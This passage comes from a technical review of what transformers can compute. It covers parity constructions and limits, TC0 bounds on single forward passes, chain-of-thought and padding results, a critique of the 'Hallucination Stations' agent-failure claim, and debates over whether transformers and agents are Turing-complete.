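Hahn's hard attention cannot do the averaging in the first step, so Chiang and Cholak drop that assumption. Their transformer is still subject to his limit for soft attention. For even *n* (counting the start marker), its output is at most 2/*n*² from zero. This gives the correct answer a probability of at most about 50.5 percent for *n* = 10 and 50.00005 percent for *n* = 1,000. But Chiang and Cholak changed the standard of success from confidence to accuracy, and their transformer was always right when they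 ran it on strings of lengths up to 1,000.

Chiang and Cholak then used layer normalisation to raise the confidence as well. This standard part of a transformer subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. It turns both (0.001, −0.001) and (0.000001, −0.000001) into (1, −1). Since a tiny difference in the input can produce a large difference in the output, the operation is not Lipschitz continuous, and Hahn's proof no longer applies. With one extra layer, they could bring the probability of the correct answer as close to 100 percent as they liked, at every input length.

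In practice, however, software adds a small constant ε, often 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, 0.001 becomes about 0.3, and 0.000001 becomes about 0.0003. Hahn's limit applies again, and in Chiang and Cholak's tests, confidence still declined as strings grew longer.

Their construction also needs the total length of the string at each position, because it uses *i*/*n*. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this requirement with a three-layer design in which the numbers for each position depend only on *i*. But they set no limit on how quickly those numbers grow. Their design also requires every position to receive information from all the others, whereas many language models let a position use only earlier ones.

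The four-layer transformer of Kozachinskiy and colleagues has neither problem. It doesn't use layer normalisation, and the gap between its outputs for odd and even strings doesn't shrink with length. It avoids Hahn's limit because its position numbers are unbounded. They include terms that grow like *i*¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000. These large values let a head put nearly all its weight on one position. The proof assumes the numbers are exact, but real models round them.

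Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that one layer is not enough. They used *average sensitivity*, the number of positions where changing the bit would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length *n*. For parity this is *n*. For a one-layer transformer it grows roughly like the square root of *n*, apart from logarithmic factors.

This result assumes a fixed size for the network that processes the output of attention. Hsu (2026) points out in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* that one layer is enough if this network can become more complex as *n* grows. If a rational function (one polynomial divided by another) does the processing, the number of heads multiplied by the function's degree has to grow in proportion to *n*. As with the perceptron, a single layer can compute parity only if some part of it grows with the input.

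### Representing parity and learning it

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their construction, using many settings, but none learned parity. Their construction suggests why. One of its weights, which helps to compute *k*/*n*, must equal 1. If it were 1.002, a string with 500 1s would produce a count of 501 and therefore the wrong answer. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the *loss*, a measure of the model's error. Near this solution, the loss rises and falls so rapidly that following its slope is unlikely to lead to the right value.

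Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this fragility affects every transformer that computes parity, provided the network is wide enough for its depth, as typical models are. Suppose the correct outputs are 1 and −1. If we change all the weights by a random amount, however small, the average squared error on sufficiently long strings will be close to 1, the same as for a model that always outputs 0. In the loss landscape, which has one point for each setting of the weights, the solutions lie at the bottom of isolated, very narrow pits.

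Expressivity theory had not predicted this difficulty, since parity is in TC0, a circuit class that theorists use as an upper limit on what transformers can compute. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each symbol, learn parity easily and compute it correctly on longer strings.

Hahn and Rofin tested their theory by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the pits became steadily sharper as the strings grew longer. For three less sensitive tasks, such as deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, the pits were far less sharp and length made little difference. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs in which training failed, but many runs succeeded, including 39 on parity with 25-bit strings. So transformers can learn parity when the training and test strings have the same short length.

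The theorem explains why they then struggle with longer strings. Even if training gets very close to weights that work at every length, the remaining error will matter once the strings are long enough. The theorem does not prove that training must fail, because it describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. It also leaves open whether models that read only from left to right have the same difficulty.

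If a model writes down the parity so far after each bit, this removes the sensitivity because each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin found little sharpness in models that do this, even for strings of about 300 bits.

### Strings of every length

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for layer normalisation with ε = 0. It requires a fixed *margin*, meaning that outputs for "yes" and "no" stay a set distance apart at all lengths. The weights that compute parity with such a margin have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so random weights have zero probability of computing it this way.

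Kövér and colleagues call parity "provably unlearnable", but their theorem also covers the task of reporting the first bit of a string, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. Zero volume does not prove that training will fail, because training moves towards a solution instead of picking weights at random. To extend the result to trained models, Kövér and colleagues treat training as a Bayesian update on random starting weights, which only approximates what training does.

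When ε is greater than zero, as it is in practice, they find that transformers cannot maintain a fixed margin at every length for any task whose answer depends on the input. By this standard, transformers can neither compute parity nor report the first bit, so the result does not show that parity is especially hard.

Other recent papers study when success on short strings carries over to longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reports that a larger model or more training examples often make no decisive difference. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all longer strings too. So if one such transformer can do a task, another that gets every string right up to that length would also get every longer string right.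 But checking every string soon becomes impractical, because there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits.

### What "transformers cannot do parity" means

The answer depends on the kind of transformer and on what counts as success:

| System and standard | Can it do parity? |
|---|---|
| Hard attention, one position per head, correct at every length | No (Hahn) |
| Soft attention, bounded position numbers, Lipschitz-continuous operations, high confidence at every length | No (Hahn) |
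| Soft attention, correct at every length with any confidence above 50 percent | Yes, with two layers (Chiang and Cholak) |
| The same, with high confidence | Yes, if ε = 0 (Chiang and Cholak) or position numbers may grow (Kozachinskiy and colleagues) |
| One layer, with a fixed-size network after attention | No (Kozachinskiy and colleagues) |
| Trained on short strings, tested on strings of the same length | Sometimes (Hahn and Rofin) |
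| Trained on short strings, tested on much longer ones | Usually not, though no theorem says that training must fail (Hahn and Rofin) |

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a measure of how far to trust a particular model, which none of these answers provides. The *zero-error horizon* is the largest size up to which a model, given a fixed prompt, solves every instance of a task correctly. For parity, the size is the number of bits. This is a strict standard. A model that was right on 99.99 percent of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits would still make about 105 mistakes, so its horizon would be below 20. The horizon also depends on the prompt as much as on the model. Results can be very different when the prompt demands only the final answer than when it allows the model to work through the bits first.

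## Limits on a single forward pass, and what written steps change

When a prompt requires an immediate one-word answer, a language model must do all its work in a single forward pass. The parity results depend on fine details of that pass, such as the form of attention. A broader theorem covers almost any form of attention and places every transformer with modest numerical precision in a class of circuits called TC0. It does not cover models that write out intermediate steps and read them back, which can do much more. A widely reported 2025 paper claimed to prove a low limit on what AI agents can do, but its proof compares the computation needed for a whole task with the computation done in one pass.

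### What TC0 contains

A threshold gate checks whether at least a fixed number of its inputs are 1. AND and OR gates are special cases. An AND gate with five inputs checks whether at least five are 1, and an OR gate checks whether at least one is. A language is in *TC0* if a family of threshold circuits recognises it, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n* and the *depth* staying below a fixed limit for every *n*. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

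A circuit's depth corresponds to its running time if gates that do not depend on one another work simultaneously. TC0 therefore contains tasks that enough parallel hardware could finish in a fixed number of steps, however long the input. Parity is one of them, because threshold gates can count as the hidden units do in Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's network.

### Turning a transformer into a circuit

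Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that threshold circuits of fixed depth can simulate any transformer with *logarithmic precision*. In such a transformer, the representation of each position takes up at most *c* · log₂ *n* bits, where *c* is a constant. Since log₂ *n* is about 10 for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million, this is enough to store the location of another token but not a copy of the whole input. The proof builds the circuit piece by piece:

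1. A function of *c* · log₂ *n* bits has only *n*ᶜ possible inputs. With *n* = 1,024 and *c* = 2, for example, it has 20 bits of input and 1,048,576 possible inputs. A circuit can therefore store the whole function as a table, with one AND gate to recognise each possible input and one OR gate for each bit of output. This takes a depth of 3.
2. The attention score between two positions depends only on their two representations, so a table can supply it. The circuit contains a copy of the table for every pair of positions, and all the copies work at once.
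3. To take a weighted average, attention has to add up *n* numbers. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can do this, with the rounding that computers normally apply. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size that have only AND, OR and NOT gates cannot, so this is where the proof needs threshold gates.
4. The rest of the layer processes each position separately, so another table is enough.

If the adding circuit has depth *s*, each transformer layer contributes 9 + 2*s* to the whole circuit's depth. Neither *s* nor the number of layers depends on *n*, so the depth is the same for ten tokens as for ten million. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a Turing machine with very little memory can print the circuit for each length, so the circuit family meets a uniformity condition.

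The tables can hold any scoring function, so the theorem covers both hard and soft attention. It also covers real models, which use a fixed 16 or 32 bits for each number, because fixed precision is a special case of precision that may grow. But the proof applies only to models that have a fixed number of layers and answer in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a model that reads its own earlier output falls outside their definition.

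They also suggest that the limit comes from a design choice. Transformers process all positions in parallel, which makes training them at a huge scale practical, and any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits.

### Five cups and an unproved assumption

Five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list of *n* rearranges them. The task is to work out the final order. Following the instructions one at a time is easy, because the cups have only 120 possible orders. Parallel hardware can also combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, as the deeper parity network does with bits, and finish in about log₂ *n* rounds. This puts the task in *NC1*, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth may grow in proportion to log *n*.

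Parity is easier than the cup task because the order of the bits doesn't matter, so counting the 1s is enough. In the cup task, the result depends on the order of the instructions. With three or four cups, the task still splits into stages that need only counting, so it is in TC0, but no such split exists for five cups. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC1 reduces to the five-cup task, so if TC0 contained that task, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

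If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve the five-cup task in one pass for lists of every length. Most theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation as a fundamental open problem, and *Applicative theories can count* (2026) still listed it as open that November. In the same month, AI systems proved a different conjecture about circuits, VP ≠ VNP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that proof concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers and does not settle whether TC0 equals NC1. If someone proved the classes equal, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem would still be correct, but it would no longer exclude the five-cup task.

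With constant precision, the exclusion doesn't need this assumption. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) places fixed-depth transformers with constant precision in AC0, the class of fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits without threshold gates. These circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. If each 1 becomes a swap of the first two cups and each 0 leaves them alone, the final order of the cups gives the parity. A transformer of this kind that could solve the five-cup task could therefore also compute parity, so none can solve it.

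Both versions of the exclusion assume that lists can be any length. They show that every such transformer makes a mistake on some long enough list, but not how long that list must be.

### Extra layers and blank tokens

A small change in the number of layers removes the limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers whose depth grows in proportion to log *n* can recognise every *regular language*, meaning any language a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise by reading left to right. The five-cup task needs only this kind of memory. These transformers can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network. In experiments, transformers needed about the depth the theory predicted to learn regular languages.

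Logarithms grow so slowly that this matters for real models. Suppose each round of combining neighbours takes two layers. Forty layers would then handle 2²⁰ instructions, or about a million. A model fixed at forty layers would still fail the task by the standard of "every length", but few users would notice.

*Padding* also lets a model do more computation, by adding blank tokens to the input. The model processes them in the same pass as everything else, so they allow more parallel work but no extra sequential steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial number of blank tokens can recognise exactly the languages in TC0. Padding therefore lets them reach the limit that Merrill and Sabharwal found, but not exceed it. If the standard conjectures are true, repeating the same layers takes transformers past that limit.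 With padding and about (log *n*)ᵈ repetitions, they recognise exactly TCᵈ, the class of threshold circuits whose depth may grow like (log *n*)ᵈ.

Anyone proving such a theorem has to choose many details, including the type of attention and the width of the network. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* finds that most of these choices don't affect what padded transformers can compute, but precision and depth do.

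Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. The theorem on padding suggests why this can help on some tasks, since the dots give the model more places to compute in parallel. But the dots cannot record an intermediate result for a later pass to use.

### How much each number of written steps adds

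A model that can write solves the five-cup task as a person would. It writes down the order of the cups after the first instruction, reads that order back, applies the second instruction and continues. Each pass only has to combine one order with one instruction, which is a small table lookup.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, extended this idea to any Turing machine that runs for a polynomial number of steps. Their transformer writes one token for each step, which records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current square of the tape, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's position. It then uses attention to find the token from the machine's previous visit to that square, which contains the last symbol written there. Simulating *t* steps therefore takes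 about *t* tokens, plus those for the output.

They also proved a limit by simulating in the other direction. A transformer that reads *n* tokens and writes *t* more runs *n* + *t* passes, and in each pass attention looks at no more than *n* + *t* positions. A Turing machine can reproduce this in roughly (*n* + *t*)² steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Together with a second limit, on memory, these simulations show how the power of a transformer grows with the number of steps it may write:

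| Written steps | For *n* = 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | Only problems solvable with memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Every regular language, and anything a Turing machine can do in time proportional to *n* |
| Any polynomial in *n* | For example, 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

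A logarithmic number of steps adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem on which it helps. Their construction needs about *n*² steps to find a path through a network with one-way links. They left open whether fewer would be enough, but *Reasoning about Reasoning* proves, in a simplified model of attention, that the number of steps must at least grow with the size of the network.

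Repeating the layers a small number of times is more powerful than writing the same number of steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes earlier results showing that a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of rounds, and can do strictly more when that number is logarithmic. One reason is that each loop updates every position's representation, while each written step adds only one token.

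The results on what written steps make possible rely on the idealised assumptions that attention averages exactly over the positions with the highest score, that a position does not attend to itself, and that the model can apply layer normalisation to a chosen part of a representation. The limits hold without these assumptions. Precision may grow in proportion to log(*n* + *t*), so the theorem about polynomial time describes a scaling family, not one model with a fixed number format and context window. The theorem also concerns what transformers can express, not whether they can learn it, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical. A separate question is whether transformers can compute everything a computer can when the number of steps has no limit.

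### The claim that agents must fail

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, also start from the limited work a model can do in a forward pass, but reach a much broader conclusion. They state as a theorem that when a prompt of *N* tokens contains a task "of complexity O(*n*³) or higher", where *n* is smaller than *N*, a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

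The one-paragraph proof starts from the fact that a model performs about *N*² · *d* operations to produce a token, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each position. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time, so some problems solvable in *n*³ steps are not solvable in *n*². Sikka and Sikka infer that a model cannot correctly carry out any task that takes more than *N*² · *d* steps.

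The mistake is to compare the computation needed for a whole task with the computation used to produce a single token. An answer of *T* tokens takes *T* passes. One of the paper's examples is to list every string of *k* tokens drawn from a set of two. For *k* = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings, so writing them all out takes about 21 million tokens, and the model's total computation grows with the length of the list. The model might run out of space or make an error, but the theorem doesn't show that it must. The paper applies the same argument to *counting* the strings, even though that takes only 19 doublings.

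A task also doesn't need *n*³ steps just because a familiar method takes that many. The paper's second example is the schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with *n* rows and *n* columns. If the matrices are in the prompt, they take up at least 2*n*² tokens. For *n* = 100, *N* is at least 20,000, so *N*² is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method needs only a million multiplications. By the paper's own formula, this task takes less computation than one pass.

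Growth rates are also of little use for judging short prompts. Sikka and Sikka measured 109 billion operations when the small model Llama-3.2-3B processed 17 tokens. A task of *n*³ steps takes only 4,096 steps when *n* = 16, yet the theorem, read literally, implies that the model must fail at it.

A sound version of the argument would set a minimum number of tokens that the model must write. Since a Turing machine can simulate the whole process in about (*N* + *T*)² steps, a task that requires *N*³ steps on such a machine needs at least about *N*¹·⁵ written tokens, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, that is about a million. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that *N*³ tokens, or a trillion, would be enough for an ideally weighted transformer. The true requirement for a given task may be anywhere between the two. A fixed token budget therefore does limit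 what a model can do, but the limit depends on the size of the budget.

Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they do not expect models that reason at length before answering to escape the limit. Their first reason is that each token still takes the same amount of computation. That is true, but many small steps can still add up to a large computation. Their second reason is that real token budgets are far too small for many tasks. This is a better argument, but it concerns how much computation people will pay for, and the theorem does not include a budget.

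They also use an unusual standard of success, counting a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task properly. The theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns is about whether answers are correct, so it cannot support the claim that a correct answer is a hallucination.

The paper then argues that one agent cannot reliably check another's work on such tasks, because checking would take at least as much computation as solving. That is false for matrix multiplication. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a proposed product in about *n*² operations, with as small a chance of error as one likes. The paper also gives the example of confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which would mean comparing about 10¹⁷ routes one by one. A method from 1962 needs only about 400 million steps. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of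 cities, but every known program for the problem has this difficulty, not just language models.

### Agents and headlines

The theorem mentions agents, but the proof never models one. An agent usually runs inside a harness, the software that manages a model's context, memory and tools. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) analyses a simple harness that looks for a path through a network. An ordinary program keeps a list of the points it has reached and calls the model only to check whether two points are linked. With *N* points, it needs at most *N*² calls. If a standard conjecture holds, a model working alone with only a very short chain of thought cannot solve the same task. An agent can also write and run a program that does most of the computation.

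Vishal Sikka accepts this. In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore quotes him telling Wired that the limit applies to "a pure LLM" and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The article also quotes him as saying of agents, "There is no way they can be reliable." The paper itself mentions composite systems as a way to reduce the problem, but its theorem makes no exception for them.

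The headlines left out this qualification. The summary of Wired's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn’t Add Up* said that a paper suggested agents were "mathematically doomed to fail", and added that the industry disagreed. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* blames such coverage for dropping the assumptions of a sound theorem about the forward pass. But the paper is also at fault, because the theorem itself includes the words "or an LLM-based agent".

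## Whether transformers can compute everything a computer can

A class of systems is *Turing-complete* if, for every function a computer program can compute, at least one system in the class can compute it too, given unlimited time and memory. Several papers have proved that transformers are Turing-complete. These proofs show what transformers can do, but they depend on definitions just as impossibility proofs do. The main doubt is whether they apply to the models people use.

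Whether transformers are Turing-complete depends on the definitions used. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) wrote in *Attention is Turing Complete* that transformers with fixed numerical precision are not Turing-complete. Li and Wang (2025) proved in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that transformers with a constant number of bits are Turing-complete. Both statements can be true because each paper allows a different part of the system to change as the task grows.

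### Simulating a Turing machine with attention

Pérez and colleagues showed how to build, for any Turing machine, a transformer that reproduces its run step by step. The network's encoder reads the input, and its decoder produces one output per step, recording the machine's state and the symbol it is reading. As in Merrill and Sabharwal's later construction, the network computes the machine's position from its past moves, then looks up what the machine last wrote on that square. Here it computes the position by averaging the moves, counting a move to the right as 1 and a move to the left as −1. After the moves right, right, left, right, the average of the four moves is 2/4, so the machine is on square 2.

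The proof assumes hard attention, which lets the decoder pick out a single earlier step. Pérez and colleagues call this assumption fundamental to their proof and leave soft attention as an open problem.

They also assume that the network stores every number as an exact fraction, however many digits it needs. After a million steps, the network represents squares 500 and 501 by 0.000500 and 0.000501, and the gap between the numbers for neighbouring squares shrinks as the run gets longer. If the machine stops within *T* steps, a number of bits proportional to log *T* is enough, but no fixed number of bits is enough for every run.

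With fixed precision, the network has only finitely many position labels. Pérez and colleagues point out that this is like giving it a larger alphabet and no other information about position. They had already proved that the output of a transformer without position information depends only on the proportions of the symbols in its input. Such a transformer produces the same output for aabb and aaabbb, so it cannot determine whether the number of a's is even.

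People often leave these conditions out. In the lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (2024), Chiang, Rawski and colleagues first state the theorem as "Transformers are Turing-complete!!!1" and label this version "too informal". Their next version specifies a decoder with position embeddings, intermediate steps and hard attention that averages over ties.

### A window that grows with the memory

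In the construction by Pérez and colleagues, the decoder can look back at every earlier step, so its context window has to grow with the running time. Li and Wang found a construction whose window grows only with the memory the task needs.

Li and Wang's transformer simulates a Post machine, which keeps its data in a queue. At each step, a Post machine removes the symbol at the front and adds one at the back. It can compute whatever a Turing machine can by storing the tape in the queue. A context window is similar because new tokens enter at one end and the oldest drop out at the other. Each token contains a tape symbol and a state, and the transformer uses the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest to determine the next token.

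The machine sometimes has to cycle through the whole queue to reach the symbol it needs. Simulating *t* steps of a Turing machine that uses *s* squares of tape can therefore take about *t* · *s* tokens. A million steps on a thousand squares could take about a billion tokens, but the window only has to hold about a thousand at a time.

The saving matters for tasks that take much more time than memory. Solving a Sokoban puzzle, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid, can take an enormous number of steps, but a program only has to keep track of the current arrangement. Li and Wang also proved the converse by showing that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing the last *s* tokens. A constant-size transformer with a window of about *s* tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to *s*, as long as *s* is at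 least the input length.

"Constant bit-size" means that the number of parameters and the precision of each one stay the same for every input. However, the model has to find the oldest token, and how far back that is depends on the window size. Li and Wang therefore use an explicit formula to change the position encoding whenever the window grows. Pérez and colleagues' argument against fixed precision assumes one position encoding for all lengths, so it does not apply here.

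If the simulated Turing machine is universal, a single set of parameters is enough to compute every computable function, because the prompt can contain the program to run.

### Fixed systems and scaling families

*Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, a blog post by Akhlaghpour (2023, substantially revised in 2024), reviews sixteen papers that claim, or might be read as claiming, that transformers are Turing-complete. By Akhlaghpour's count, five make the claim incorrectly, and eight describe models that resemble transformers but work in critically different ways.

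The first version of the post also said that transformers obviously cannot be Turing-complete, because a machine with a finite number of states can simulate any of them. Akhlaghpour later withdrew this argument after learning that a transformer's design sets no maximum input length. The revised post allows any finite precision and context windows of any length.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, credit the blog post as their inspiration but are stricter. They define a *fixed system* as a combination of three things:

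- a transformer with set weights, precision and window
- a rule for choosing the next token from the transformer's probabilities
- a *context manager*, the software that decides which tokens the transformer receives at each step

A *scaling family* is a collection of transformers whose window or precision grows with input length. A proof that fixed systems are Turing-complete must show that, for every computable function, a single system computes it on inputs of every length, while a proof for a scaling family can use a different transformer for each length. Cui and colleagues discuss sixteen earlier papers and find that fourteen let the window grow. Only two of those fourteen, including Li and Wang's, keep the precision constant.

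They compare these proofs with a result about circuits. In 1972 John Savage showed that if a machine can do a task in time *T*, then for each input length a circuit of size about *T*² can do it. Nobody concludes from this that a single circuit is universal. In their view, the proofs about transformers likewise show what resources a task needs, not that any one deployed model is Turing-complete.

The comparison with circuit families is a little unfair to the transformer proofs, because a circuit family may use an unrelated circuit for each input length, which is why some circuit families can decide undecidable languages. Pérez and colleagues use the same weights at every length, and Li and Wang change only the position encoding, using a formula that a program can calculate. Neither family can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Still, Cui and colleagues are right that a deployed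 model does not gain precision or a longer context window when its input is longer.

### What a fixed model can do with different context managers

A context manager can make the question trivial. If it can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. Cui and colleagues therefore concentrate on simple managers, which can store text and move tokens into and out of the window but cannot run general algorithms. With the same fixed model, the results differ greatly:

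| What the context manager does | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | At most what a machine with constant memory can |
| Removes one token from the front of the text and adds one at the end | Exactly what a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input |
| Removes one token and may add two | Everything a Turing machine can |
| Reads from and writes to an unlimited memory | Everything a Turing machine can |

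Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex have a command that replaces part of a long conversation with a summary. In Cui and colleagues' version, the system reads its input until the window is full, summarises the contents and then reads on. Everything it retains must fit in the window. If there are 100,000 possible tokens and the window holds a million of them, the window can have at most about 10^5,000,000 different contents. That number doesn't grow with the input, so the system can recognise only regular languages.

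Such a system cannot check whether two strings are identical if they can be of any length. There are more long strings than possible summaries, so two different strings must leave the system with the same summary, and it then treats them alike. For similar reasons, it cannot recognise palindromes or check binary addition at every length. It could still succeed on strings that fit comfortably in the window.

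In the **appending** method, the manager keeps the whole text in a queue and gives the model only the first few tokens. After each step, it removes the first token and adds the model's output to the end. The queue never grows longer than the original input, so the system's memory is proportional to the input's length. Cui and colleagues proved that this system can simulate every Turing machine that uses at most that much memory, even if the model receives only two tokens at a time.

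A chatbot normally generates each token from the most recent tokens, not from those at the front of a queue. If the software simply discards older text, nothing outside the context window can affect the answer, so the system again has only constant memory.

Cui and colleagues' proof builds on *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024), which studied systems that may add up to two tokens to a queue for each one they remove. The queue can then grow without limit, which makes such systems Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues sketch how a model that produces one token at a time could do the same. The manager would call the model twice, with a different control token each time, before removing a token from the queue.

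**External memory.** In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory that it could read and write. Without such a memory, a deterministic model that accepts only strings of limited length is a finite-state machine. With the memory and suitable prompts, the model simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, without any change to its weights. A machine of that size has at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so an experimenter can test the model on all of them.

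Cui and colleagues point out that this evidence is experimental, because Schuurmans did not prove how a transformer carries out each step. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini see a different weakness, that separate programs had to interpret the model's output and manage the memory. The universal system is therefore the model combined with that software.

The halting problem is also undecidable for Turing-complete systems, but it is decidable in principle for a fixed model that only summarises, because the system's memory is finite.

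### Finite precision without a fixed window

Finite precision can also stop a transformer from being Turing-complete, even without a fixed window. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) let a single finite-precision transformer read and write text of any length. They proved that no transformer of the kind they define can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, however many intermediate steps it writes.

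The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … shows how the proof works. Every additional "+ 1" changes the answer, so the model must never treat two such sums alike. Suppose it stores numbers with three decimal places and a maximum of 1,000:

1. Rounding makes the position encoding repeat itself after a certain number of positions.
2. Before attention turns its scores into shares, each position has a weight that is either zero or at least 0.001. If more than a million positions have a positive weight, the total exceeds 1,000 and overflows. Attention then divides by a total that counts as infinite, so every share becomes zero.
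3. Once the sum is long enough, adding a suitable number of further copies of "+ 1" makes no difference. Either their weights are zero, or the total has already overflowed. The model gives both sums the same answer, and at least one answer is wrong.

The proof relies on this treatment of overflow, so a model with different arithmetic would need its own proof. It also assumes a standard position encoding that is the same for all lengths. It does not cover Li and Wang's transformers because they use hard attention and change their position encoding as the window grows.

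### Confidence at infinite precision

Qiao and colleagues also considered transformers that calculate with exact real numbers. They proved that changing one token before the last position changes the output by at most a constant times (ln *n*)ᴸ⁻¹/*n*, where *n* is the length of the text in tokens and *L* is the number of layers. For three layers and a constant of 1, this limit is about 0.048 for a thousand tokens and 0.0002 for a million.

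The bound resembles Hahn's earlier one for soft attention, but it applies to models in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. This restriction introduces logarithms into the bound. In the first layer, the change at position *j* is at most proportional to 1/*j*. The next layer averages these changes, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* is roughly ln *n*, each further layer can add another factor of ln *n*. Qiao and colleagues constructed transformers that reach this bound up to a constant factor, so it cannot be improved by more than that factor.

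The bound matters for tasks in which one symbol decides the answer. For example, the expression (((0 + 0) + 0) + 1), with any number of zeros, equals 1, but changing the last plus sign to a multiplication sign makes it equal 0. At some point the model has to write a different token for each expression, but if the expressions are long, its scores for the possible tokens are almost the same for both. The correct token's lead over the others therefore cannot stay above a fixed minimum for both expressions. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't solve this, because the model's output still has to depend on one symbol in a very long text.

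As with parity, this limits the model's confidence, not its accuracy. Qiao and colleagues prove a different kind of result for models that always choose the highest-scoring token, however small its lead. If training spreads its outcomes continuously over the possible weights, and the model may write out its work in only a limited number of ways, then training has zero probability of producing a model that is right on inputs of every length.

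Like the zero-volume result of Kövér and colleagues about parity, this has little bearing on real training, because real weights are rounded. Rounding leaves only finitely many possible settings, so a correct one, if it exists, can have a positive probability. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their infinite-precision results holds at finite precision. With rounding, the winning token's lead cannot be smaller than the smallest positive number the format can store, and extra layers can amplify that lead.

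A limit on transformers that calculate exactly does not apply to transformers that round, even though rounding sounds weaker. A transformer that rounds is not a special case of one that calculates exactly, because rounding can turn a tiny difference into a larger one. Qiao and colleagues say it remains an open problem whether their infinite-precision transformers could be Turing-complete without the extra conditions.

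### An agent that is Turing-complete

Qiao and colleagues proved that an agent built from finite-precision transformers can be Turing-complete. The agent has a memory, a transformer that decides whether to continue, a transformer that carries out one step, and four simple tools. The memory holds the tape of a Turing machine, with marks showing the machine's position and state. In each cycle, one tool cuts out the short piece of tape around the marks, the second transformer rewrites that piece, and another tool puts it back. A run of *t* steps takes at most *t* + 1 decisions about whether to continue. The tools are the same for every Turing machine, and one transformer can do the work of both if a symbol in the prompt indicates which task is needed.

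The transformer that carries out the steps always receives a short text, so it avoids the problem with long sums. However, the transformer that decides whether to continue reads the entire memory, which can grow without limit. This agent is therefore not a fixed system under Cui and colleagues' definition. This looks easy to fix, since the second transformer mainly checks for a mark that means "stop", which a simple tool could also do.

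Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. Each model worked in two ways. As a single model, it had to solve the whole expression in one reply. As an agent, it chose the next operation in one call, calculated it in another and replaced that part of the expression with the result. The software did no arithmetic and did not correct mistakes.

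With 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. Over all the expressions, GLM4.5-air had the following results:

| | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Cut-off or wrongly formatted answers | 11 | 90 |

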